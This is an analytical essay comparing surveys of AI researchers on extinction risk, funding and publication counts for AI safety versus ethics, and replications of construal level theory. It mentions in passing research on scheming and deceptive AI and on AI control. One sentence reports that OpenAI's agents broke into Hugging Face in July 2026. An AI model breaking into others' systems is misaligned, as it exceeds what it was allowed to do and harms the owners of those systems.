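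Respondents who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, about half of the sample, were more likely than those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%). The survey did not define AGI, but the term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name privacy (5% against 2%). This is limited evidence that attention to AGI does not crowd out concern about present harms, because more of those who disagreed named hype as their worry (10% against 2%), which left fewer of them to name anything else.

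The paper also reports that researchers and the British public largely agree about harms. That comparison comes from a different question, in which people ticked possible negative effects of AI on a list from a 2023 official UK survey. Both groups' top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public were not asked to name their one greatest worry, so we don't know whether they would have named extinction more often than the researchers did. The groups differed much more over benefits, with 87% of researchers and 57% of the public saying that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

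### The 5% chance of extinction and the dispute over it

A more famous figure is the 5% chance of extinction that AI researchers supposedly predict. It comes from AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley that surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses.

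The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents saw one of three versions, which asked about the next 100 years, about people's inability to control AI, or with neither condition. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. Grace and colleagues also report that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

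In the same survey, more than half of the respondents thought that six of the listed scenarios deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality. According to the news site DailyAI, over 70% were significantly worried about each of several dangers, including deepfakes, the manipulation of public opinion, engineered weapons and authoritarian control. The survey is known for its extinction figure, but it also found widespread concern about harms that AI was already causing or could soon cause.

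Several researchers objected to the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published soon after the results came out:

- Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them took a "doomer" perspective and that some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task.
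- Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, and that such speculation was a smokescreen for more urgent problems.
- Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics.

The magazine also noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers take that risk seriously.

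She gave a fuller answer in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners cannot have produced that figure.

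This last check answers the charge of bias, but it lends some support to another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents were not carefully analyzing the risk. The median stayed the same among people who had barely considered the question, which may reflect a habit of answering "5%" when unsure. However, Grace notes that respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

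The form of the question can also greatly affect the answers. In one study that AI Impacts discusses, respondents saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace doubts that this explains her result. She argues that a person who thinks the chance is tiny but feels obliged to give a whole percentage would enter 0% or 1%, and she knows of no other study that has found such an effect.

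She concedes that it is unclear what respondents had in mind. Some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, so a headline reporting a 5% chance of extinction overstates the survey's finding.

### How all three results can be true

A researcher could consistently think there is a 5% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity, worry most about misinformation because she sees it every day, and believe that AI will do more good than harm. Her estimate would match the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey. She would also count toward the 8.8% for misinformation in the London survey and be among the 87% who see the benefits as at least equal to the risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate study in which about 41% of AI scientists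 saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

| | Saeri and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September–November 2025 | June–July 2024 | October 2023 |
| Respondents | 272 specialists in AI risk | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 2,778 authors in leading AI venues |
| Question | How likely is each level of harm by late 2030? | What one thing worries you most? | How likely is extinction or something similar? |
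| Main result | More than 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of 24 risks | 3.4% name existential risk | Median of 5% or 10% |

The studies also sampled different groups. Many published AI researchers work on medical images or translation and have no professional reason to think about catastrophe, whereas Delphi panelists needed experience in AI risk to qualify. So the gap between the surveys could mean that specialists understand the danger better, or that the people who chose to specialize were already worried. These explanations can't be distinguished using a survey taken at a single time.

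Self-selection affects each survey differently, and the two larger teams have argued about response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the London survey, counting the 7,595 people who started it. AI Impacts puts that survey's rate at 4%, counting only the 4,260 people whose answers the team used, and reports 15% for its own. Both figures for the London survey are right. Even a 15% response rate leaves out most of the field, so the results could be skewed if people's reasons for not answering are related to their views.

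Some people decline to take part in AI surveys because they object to the research. In its 2024 round, AI Impacts sent people who hadn't responded a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to avoid what they thought such research leads to, including long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Dietterich refused for a similar reason. Critics who believe that concern about future risks distracts from present harms may therefore be missing from surveys about existential risk, which would push the risk estimates up. Grace thinks such people are too few to matter much.

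All three surveys took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and researchers' views may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could support that because of the risk of extinction, but also because of job losses or cyberattacks.

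## Where institutions put their money, rules and research

Institutions' papers, grants and laws are a different kind of evidence from surveys, and this evidence is mixed. Private donors appear to give far more to AI safety than to groups that work on present harms, and safety papers recently overtook ethics papers at the main AI conferences. Legislators have acted on both kinds of harm, and policymakers paid less attention to extinction at their 2025 summit than at earlier ones.

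Every count of spending or research on "AI safety" depends on what the term means. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), one common definition, as old as the phrase itself, limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. But a grant for "AI safety" may pay for work on extinction risk or for work on chatbots that flatter their users and invent facts. Research on present harms is usually called "AI ethics".

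### Research papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the most recent count, covering 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the papers into safety, ethics or neither, based on their titles and abstracts, and to drop those in which the concern was only a side note. They defined safety narrowly, as research on aligning highly capable systems with human aims, understanding them, or securing them against misuse and loss of control. They defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups.

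| | 2020 | 2025 | Total, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) | 2,182 |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) | 4,226 |
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 69,290 |

Ethics research grew along with safety research. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, while the total number of papers nearly tripled. But safety started from almost nothing and was ahead by 2025. Its lead was wider at the seven conferences that don't specialize in ethics, at 6.4% to 4.2%.

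Few of the safety papers were about catastrophe. Three topics made up 72% of them: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (training a model to behave as people intend). Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. A researcher may study interpretability to catch an AI that deceives its makers, or out of curiosity, and readers can rarely tell which from an abstract.

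The 28 papers probably undercount work on catastrophe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that safety researchers often release new work as preprints or blog posts. They therefore gathered many of their safety papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. Their sample had 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences, but these totals depend on how they collected the papers and don't show the relative size of the fields. They found that ethics papers dealt mainly with injustice and tangible harm and safety papers mainly with anticipated risks, but that concerns about opaque systems and inadequate governance appeared in both.

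With a broader definition of safety, the two fields look about the same size. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched twelve conferences for keywords from each field and had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two. Their safety category includes robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile input), which Silva and Oduro do not count as safety. Which field is bigger therefore depends on whether problems such as a self-driving car misreading a dirty road sign count as safety problems.

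Roytburg and Miller also mapped who writes papers with whom. About 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The separation is incomplete, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had work that matched keywords from both fields.

The two fields differ most in whether they mention the people an AI system harms. Silva and Oduro found that 78% of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. Their particular concern is racism against Black people. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro concede that their definitions partly produce this result, because they assigned most work on social bias to ethics. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race,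 regardless of field, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others studied harm caused by safety measures, such as toxic-language filters that penalize speakers of African American English.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) started from 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. The companies focused increasingly on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before a product's release, while universities had come to do almost all the research on bias.

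They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. With credit for joint work divided, companies had the equivalent of 8 papers on misinformation and universities had 53. None of the papers covered addiction or attachment to chatbots, although families were already suing the company Character.ai over harm to teenagers.

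The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, and only about 16% of those concerned safety. Many of the papers that matched the search words were not about harm, since only 18% of those on finance counted as safety research. The search words also include no term for discrimination, the present harm that critics mention most.

Research done before a product's release can address present harms. For example, a company may train a chatbot in the laboratory not to flatter its users, and flattery by chatbots is a harm people already experience. Strauss and colleagues found several papers on chatbot flattery in the alignment category. Their evidence supports the narrower criticism that companies publish little about how their products behave in public use.

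### Grants

The imbalance is clearest in philanthropy. Manifund, a charity that itself makes AI safety grants, keeps a list of the field's main funders. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give $1 billion in 2026. The eight funders with figures for 2025 gave about $566 million in total. The expected total for 2026, including newcomers such as the OpenAI Foundation, is about $1.85 billion.

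These totals are rough. Some funders pass on money they receive from others, so the sums may count the same dollars twice. According to notes in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, at least one of the 2026 figures comes from doubling half a year's giving, and nobody outside knows how much non-public grants add. The label is also broad. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million, or 86% of its 2025 grants, to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorted 89 organizations based on their websites. A website can show that a group works on AI, but often not how much of its work concerns extinction.

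AlgorithmWatch argued in September 2025 that such grants show superintelligence taking priority over democracy and corporate accountability. It cited $336 million from Open Philanthropy for alignment research, apparently a total for several years. If so, the foundation gave more than that in 2025 alone.

There is no comparable list for work on present harms, but the available figures are much smaller. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work, without saying over what period. Even if they had spent it all in one year, it would have been about half of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Individual grants are usually in the hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars. The Ford Foundation, one of the main supporters of AI ethics, has funded two of the best-known groups: the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased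 systems, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after Google forced her out.

| Ford Foundation grant | 2021 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years |
| DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years | $1.10 million over 2 years |

Ford's annual funding rose about fourfold for the League and by about two thirds for DAIR. Both new grants came after the spring of 2023, when extinction was in the news, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden loss of money for work on present harms. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have decided on these before the headlines could affect them, and both groups might have received more if nobody had talked about extinction.

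A larger problem is that "AI ethics funding" leaves out most of the money societies spend on present harms. Police investigate fraud that uses cloned voices, privacy regulators investigate companies that scrape personal data, and courts hear claims of discrimination by software. Few such public bodies support research on loss of control, so comparing philanthropic budgets exaggerates how preoccupied the world is with extinction. These comparisons also omit companies' internal spending on both present harms and future risks.

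### Laws and official remits

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for both kinds of harm. It requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. It also sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing, where the usual danger is an unfair or unaccountable decision.

| Rule | Main target | Timing |
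|---|---|---|
| EU duties on powerful general-purpose models | Severe, large-scale risk | Since August 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Severe risk from the most advanced models | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | Discrimination and unsafe decisions | Postponed in 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery | Sexual abuse through images | From 2 December 2026 |
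| California's ban on AI-only firing decisions | Unfair dismissal | Adopted in 2026 |

Like the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 aims at severe risk. The EU's delay supports the critics less than it first appears to. In 2026 the EU postponed its main protections against biased hiring software and left its duties on the most powerful models in place. But the European Commission's stated reasons, that technical standards were not ready and that companies faced too heavy a burden, were unrelated to extinction. The law that postponed the high-risk duties also introduced the ban on intimate imagery. And the EU's concept of severe risk covers some present harms, including the large-scale spread of discriminatory content.

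A tally of new laws would also be misleading because many present harms were already illegal. A bank that rejects applicants because they are Black breaks discrimination law whether a clerk or a program makes the decision, and using a cloned voice to swindle someone is fraud. A legislature that cares equally about both kinds of harm might still pass more new statutes on severe risk because fewer existing laws cover it. The tally would also leave out enforcement, without which a ban gives no protection.

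The largest AI developers also publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Silva and Oduro report that these documents concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no threshold for discrimination. A company could release a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment without crossing any threshold in its framework. Two exceptions are NVIDIA, which requires an independent ethics committee to review any model that discriminates unlawfully on a large scale, and Cohere, which covers harm from ordinary use. Other companies may deal with discrimination under separate policies.

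When the British government launched its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it planned work ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The priorities became serious dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Since bias, fraud and child sexual abuse are all present harms, the government seems to have sorted harms by their connection to crime and national security, with little regard to whether they were present or future.

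### Attention among policymakers and the public

Two events in the same week of 2023 suggest that the attention given to present harms and future risks depends heavily on the forum. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as severe risks. On 1 November Britain opened the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with misinformation, discrimination and automation.

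This emphasis did not last. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes how policymakers focused on safety at the 2023 and 2024 meetings but moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. A stable institutional preference for distant dangers would be unlikely to fade within two years, as AI systems became more capable.

Some institutions have given existential risk from AI little attention. For *WHO and artificial intelligence*, Tucker (2025) read all eight reports that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and 2024 on foresight, the systematic study of possible futures. Stories of superintelligence and existential risk were rare and appeared only in introductions, where they helped to make the exercise seem urgent. The reports mostly discussed particular uses of AI in health care and their problems, such as poor data, weak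 infrastructure and bias.

If concern about existential risk crowds out other subjects, interest in those subjects should fall as that concern spreads. Google searches give little sign of this. Searches for "AI ethics" were about one standard deviation higher in the months after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. Searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher, while searches for autonomous weapons were half a standard deviation lower. Critics of the industry such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before, perhaps because journalists covering the warnings looked for people who disagreed.

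Much of the rise in searches could come from growing general interest in AI. With that interest accounted for, an increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with an increase of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a decrease of 0.3 in searches for "copyright", and no clear change for most other topics. "Copyright" is a poor measure of interest in AI harms because most people who search for it are not thinking of AI. The adjustment also assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year when new AI products kept appearing. The figures are evidence against existential risk rapidly crowding out much of the interest in present harms, but they can't exclude a small effect.

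Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue by contrast that speculation about existential threats should not obscure the harms that large AI models do to individuals, society and the environment. They attribute the gap in visibility to power, private interests and geopolitics. The search figures do not refute this, because searches for algorithmic bias can rise while bias still gets too little attention for the damage it does. But a gap at one moment is no evidence that talk of extinction caused it. Harms to the environment or to poorly paid data workers might be just as hard to see if no one had ever raised extinction.

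Crowding out also requires the two causes to compete for the same money or attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) argue in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that this does not happen among individuals. The causes could still compete within institutions, because a committee has a fixed number of meetings and a foundation has a fixed budget. Whether they do depends largely on where the money or time would otherwise go. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, a charity best known for recommending programmes against malaria and other diseases of poverty. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, malaria charities might gain more than campaigners against biased algorithms. Britain's summit is a likelier case of crowding out, since ministers could have used the time for each session on loss of control to discuss something else.

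### Why an institution might favour one kind of risk

An institution's mandate is the simplest explanation for which AI risks it works on. A health agency deals with health, and a security institute deals with threats to security, whatever their staff think about extinction. The WHO reports fit this explanation well. The British renaming allows a further test because the government changed an existing organization's remit. If work on bias stopped after February 2025 while most of the staff stayed, the change in mandate was responsible. If researchers with a strong interest in bias continued that work under another heading, their own priorities mattered too.

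Funders' ethical views could explain the large AI safety grants. Several of the big donors have links to effective altruism, and some of its supporters are longtermists, who believe today's decisions should give heavy weight to the interests of people in the far future. But a donor could make the same grants without that belief. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that extinction "is not something in the very distant future" and that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was dead. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who considered replacement by more intelligent machines a more serious threat than bias. Both arguments rest on the size of the loss, and Tegmark's also rests on how soon it could happen. To separate the two motives, one could ask donors whether they would fund the same work if they counted only the deaths of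 everyone now alive and ignored later generations. Donors who would fund the same work are not relying on longtermism.

Silva and Oduro offer a harsher explanation. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, they argue that AI safety takes a Western, white and wealthy idea of the human being as its standard, so that harm to Black people counts as "bias" while harm that would reach everyone else counts as "catastrophe". Their theory predicts that race would be nearly absent from safety papers, as it is, but so would a simple division of subjects between two fields. Studies of language filters that harm Black users are stronger evidence for the theory, because the safety measure itself causes the harm, yet the researchers published the work as ethics. They may have had practical reasons, such as expecting reviewers at ethics conferences to understand the topic better.

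Strauss and colleagues stress company interest as an explanation, together with the influence of ideas about existential risk. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own chatbot may help people who want to sue it, whereas a paper on aligning a future system carries no such danger. But universities, which have no product to protect, neglect the high-risk areas almost as much, at 6% against 4% for companies. A better test would follow individual researchers, because many move between companies and universities. If a scientist publishes on misinformation at a university, stops when she joins a company and starts again after she leaves, the employer probably made the difference. Comparing what companies publish with what they study internally would help even more, but outsiders rarely see the internal work.

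Some harms are also easier to measure. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers used automated metrics and about 1% studied human participants. A researcher can run ten thousand attacks on a model in an afternoon. Studying whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier requires teenage participants, their parents' consent, months of observation and usually data that only the company holds. This difference could help explain why red-teaming is popular and, since nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, why papers on catastrophe are rare. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give accredited researchers access to usage records, with privacy protections. If lack of data is holding back research on present harms, that research should grow quickly once researchers have access.

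Finally, institutions may be dividing the labour, which is how the organizers at Bletchley justified their programme. From the inside, this can look the same as neglect, because in both cases each organization leaves certain harms to others. The difference is whether anyone else takes on those harms. After the British institute stopped working on bias, for example, one could check whether the privacy and equality regulators took on more AI cases, and whether the government gave them the money to do it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when safety and ethics researchers work side by side without engaging with each other, problems that belong to both fields can go unaddressed.

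These explanations can all apply at once. The OpenAI Foundation's planned grants may reflect a sincere fear of catastrophe, the interests of the company it is tied to and the availability of easily funded projects.

### Why a budget is poor evidence about anyone's psychology

Funding can favour extinction research even when most people feel more strongly about present harms. Suppose 998 people each give $100 to groups that fight biased algorithms, and two people each give $10 million to research on extinction. Extinction research gets 99.5% of the money, although 99.8% of the donors gave to fight present harms.

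Even a single donor's choices can mislead readers about which problem the donor thinks is worse. A programme officer may think biased hiring is a worse wrong than a small risk of catastrophe and still fund work on catastrophe, because lawyers and regulators already deal with hiring and an extra dollar would achieve more elsewhere. Spending also depends on what the work costs. Safety experiments on a large model may need millions of dollars' worth of computing, while an audit of a hiring program may need two researchers and a set of invented CVs. If the officer funds one of each, her budget will greatly exaggerate her concern about the future.

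An institution also cannot perceive a danger as near or far. Its budget comes out of votes, compromises, legal duties and last year's commitments, and a committee may approve a plan that none of its members would have chosen alone. To learn whether distance in time affects grantmakers, researchers would have to study the grantmakers themselves, for example by showing each one pairs of proposals that differ only in when the harm would occur. The grantmakers would have to choose as private individuals, because otherwise their answers might only reflect their institution's mandate.

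## Construal level theory and its replications

According to construal level theory, people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones, and abstract thinking gives moral principles more influence over their judgements. Someone might therefore condemn a catastrophe in 2050 more strongly than the same catastrophe next week. But in recent large replications, distance had little or no effect on how abstractly people thought, and experiments on moral judgement have produced conflicting results.

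### The chain from distance to moral judgement

In *Temporal Construal* (2003), the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people represent distant-future events by a few essential features and near-future events by their concrete details. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), they applied the idea to four kinds of distance: time, space, social distance (a stranger compared with a friend) and likelihood (an improbable event compared with a probable one). They start from the premise that people directly experience only themselves, here and now, and have to construct everything else in their minds. According to the theory, the further something is from direct experience, the more abstractly people represent it. Trope and Liberman call concrete representations low-level construals and abstract ones high-level construals.

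Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate the theory with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and the value of celebrating the couple's love. The day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary that defends the theory, suggests that minds might work this way because abstract features change less over distance. In the wedding example, the hotel may change during the year while the purpose of the wedding stays the same.

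The theory's application to morality comes from Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), who proposed in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* that people find immoral acts more offensive, and good acts more virtuous, when the acts are distant. They reasoned that moral principles are abstract and general, while excuses usually depend on the details of a situation. In one of their stories, a brother and sister have sex once, use contraception and agree not to do it again. Someone who imagines this from a distance thinks of incest and condemns it, but someone who imagines it up close also notices the precautions and may be more lenient.

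Eyal and Liberman extended the argument from single acts to values in general in the chapter *Morality and psychological distance*. Some evidence supports this. In a 2009 experiment described in *Manipulating the odds*, people's values were more closely related to their plans for the distant future than to those for the near future.

Suppose a benefits agency uses software that wrongly flags claimants from an ethnic minority as likely fraudsters and stops their payments. The table compares what the theory implies about this present harm and about extinction from AI.

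| Link in the chain | Extinction from AI | Biased benefits algorithm | Status of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event seems far off | Decades away and uncertain | Happening now, in one's own country | Assumed |
| People represent it abstractly | The end of humanity | A letter, a frozen payment, unpaid rent | Tested on everyday activities, assumed for AI |
| Abstract features gain weight | The value of human life | Details such as the agency's backlog keep their weight | Some evidence from people's plans, assumed for AI |
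| Moral judgement becomes stronger | Severe blame for reckless developers | Milder blame for the agency | Tested on short stories, with contradictory results |

Not everyone sees extinction as far off. Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, takes seriously the chance that it will come within a decade. The benefits case can even be more distant than extinction. A well-paid reader who has never claimed benefits may feel socially remote from the claimants, whereas extinction would kill her and her children. Trope and Liberman hold that the four distances have similar effects, but it is unclear how to weigh the claimants' social distance against extinction's distance in time and likelihood.

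Some people think of extinction from AI abstractly, but this may be because nobody knows which system would cause it or how, rather than because it seems distant. A writer who expected it next year could describe it in little more detail than one who expected it in 2050.

The step from abstract thinking to stronger condemnation is also doubtful. Fairness is as abstract a value as survival, so someone who thinks abstractly about the benefits software may see discrimination and condemn it more. The details in the story of the brother and sister are excuses, but those in the benefits case are mixed. A shortage of staff excuses the agency, while a mother who lost her home makes its conduct look worse. The prediction that distance strengthens condemnation holds only if the details that fade with distance are mostly excuses.

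### Robin Hanson's "near" and "far"

The economist Robin Hanson brought the theory to people who speculate about the future. His blog post *Near-Far Summary* reduces it to the rule that near aspects of a thing bring other near aspects to mind, and far aspects bring other far ones. In his lists, as given on an Alignment Forum page, "near" goes with here, now, me and us, likely local events, concrete detail, and safe, feasible acts. "Far" goes with there, then and them, unlikely global events, core features, symbolic concerns, confident predictions and polarized opinions.

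Talk of extinction from AI fits the second list well. It concerns a hypothetical global event, and both believers and sceptics often sound very sure of themselves. Hanson thinks people in far mode tend to be overconfident whichever side they take. Discussing AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people consistently give overconfident estimates of things that are abstract and far away. He also noted that researchers give different dates for human-level AI when the question changes, for example when they are asked when most people will lose their jobs.

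Hanson believes that far thinking makes people less selfish and that civilization depends on the perspective and self-control it allows, but he also calls far minds "more deluded and hypocritical". This goes beyond Eyal, Liberman and Trope's moral prediction because it implies that people may hold high ideals about distant matters without acting on them. The Argument's poll, in which many voters thought extinction from AI likely but few made AI a priority, fits the pattern he would expect. Voters could also answer that way because they doubt that the government can do anything about the risk.

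His complaint about AI differs from that of critics who want more attention for present harms. He thinks AI risk takes up too much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future, and that they should study other scenarios roughly in proportion to how likely they are, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. This compares AI risk with other possible futures and implies nothing about whether biased algorithms matter more or less. Because his lists come from construal level theory, they depend on the same experiments.

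### How psychologists measure abstraction

The most widely used measure of construal level is the Behavior Identification Form, which Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 activities, each with two descriptions, and asks people which they prefer. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock", which describes how a person does it, and "securing the house", which describes why. A person's score is the number of abstract, or "why", descriptions they choose.

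Liberman and Trope used it in 1998 in one of the theory's founding experiments, asking 32 people to imagine doing 19 of the activities either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions (effect size d = 0.92). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who imagined next year would have the more abstract score about 74% of the time. In 2006 Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving to a new flat either about 3 miles away or over 3,000 miles away, near Los Angeles. Those who imagined the more distant flat chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55), and would have the more abstract score in about 65% of such pairs.

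Both experiments were small. With 16 people in each group, the 1998 study needed a true effect of about d = 1 to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. Its result was compatible with effects from d = 0.18, which is small, to d = 1.66, which is very large.

When journals prefer positive results, small studies can make a tiny effect look large. Suppose the true effect is tiny and 100 teams each test it on 30 people. A few teams will find a large difference by luck, and only a large difference is significant in so small a sample. If only those teams publish, the published studies will all show a large effect. This is publication bias, and repeating the same kind of small study won't reveal it.

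### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis estimates an average effect from many studies. According to Calderon and colleagues, Soderberg and colleagues published the most comprehensive one on construal level theory in 2015. They concluded that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction and on its supposed consequences, such as predictions and choices. After they corrected for bias, their estimate was lower but still clearly positive, with a 95% interval that started at 0.23.

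Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in a 2024 preprint using newer corrections for publication bias. Their estimate of the effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero. They also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of their size should produce, even if the average effect were real.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack had reached a similar view in a 2022 blog post titled *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*. He collected 3,970 test results from 200 articles and estimated that only 14% of the tests researchers had run would have been significant without selective reporting. In Trope's own articles, 74% of the reported tests were significant. The 14% estimate is rough because it included tests unrelated to the theory. Schimmack also predicted that a large replication Calderon and colleagues were then planning would find effects below d = 0.2.

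These corrections depend on assumptions about which studies go unpublished, and Soderberg and Maier reached different answers because they made different assumptions. New data collected under a plan fixed in advance avoid this problem.

### The multilab replication

Calderon and colleagues wrote their study as a registered report, so reviewers judged the plan before the data came in and the results could not affect whether the journal published it. They had difficulty finding an experiment to replicate. They screened 106 candidates, many of which used measures that failed an online pretest. The pretest directly instructed people to think in abstract or concrete terms, and only one of five measures, the Behavior Identification Form, shifted as expected, with a large effect (d = 1.42).

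They replicated the 1998 and 2006 experiments as closely as they could. For social distance and likelihood, they found no suitable original experiment, so they adapted the same design. From July 2023 to October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people, whose average age was 21.6. Each person took part in one of the four experiments and received either the near or the far version.

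| Distance | Near version | Far version | Original d | Replication d (95% interval) | Random pairs in which the far-group member scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 52 in 100 |
| Space | A flat near one's own city | A flat near a distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 51 in 100 |
| Social | A person like oneself | A person unlike oneself | None | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 42 in 100 |
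| Likelihood | A friend has a 95% chance of moving | A friend has a 5% chance of moving | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 51 in 100 |

The effect of time was in the predicted direction but about a tenth of the original size. On average, people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined next year chose 9.41. An experiment would need almost 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, while the median experiment in the earlier literature had 70.

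The effect also varied across the 19 activities. On five, people chose the abstract description significantly more often when they imagined next year, but on five others they chose it significantly less often. If greater distance made people think more abstractly in general, one would expect a more consistent pattern.

The effects of space and likelihood were too small to distinguish from zero. Social distance had the opposite effect to the one the theory predicts. For example, a 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, who is 26 and has a similar education and interests, or about Paul, who is 44 and has little in common with her. The theory predicts that she will describe Paul's actions more abstractly, but participants described the actions of people like Hannah more abstractly.

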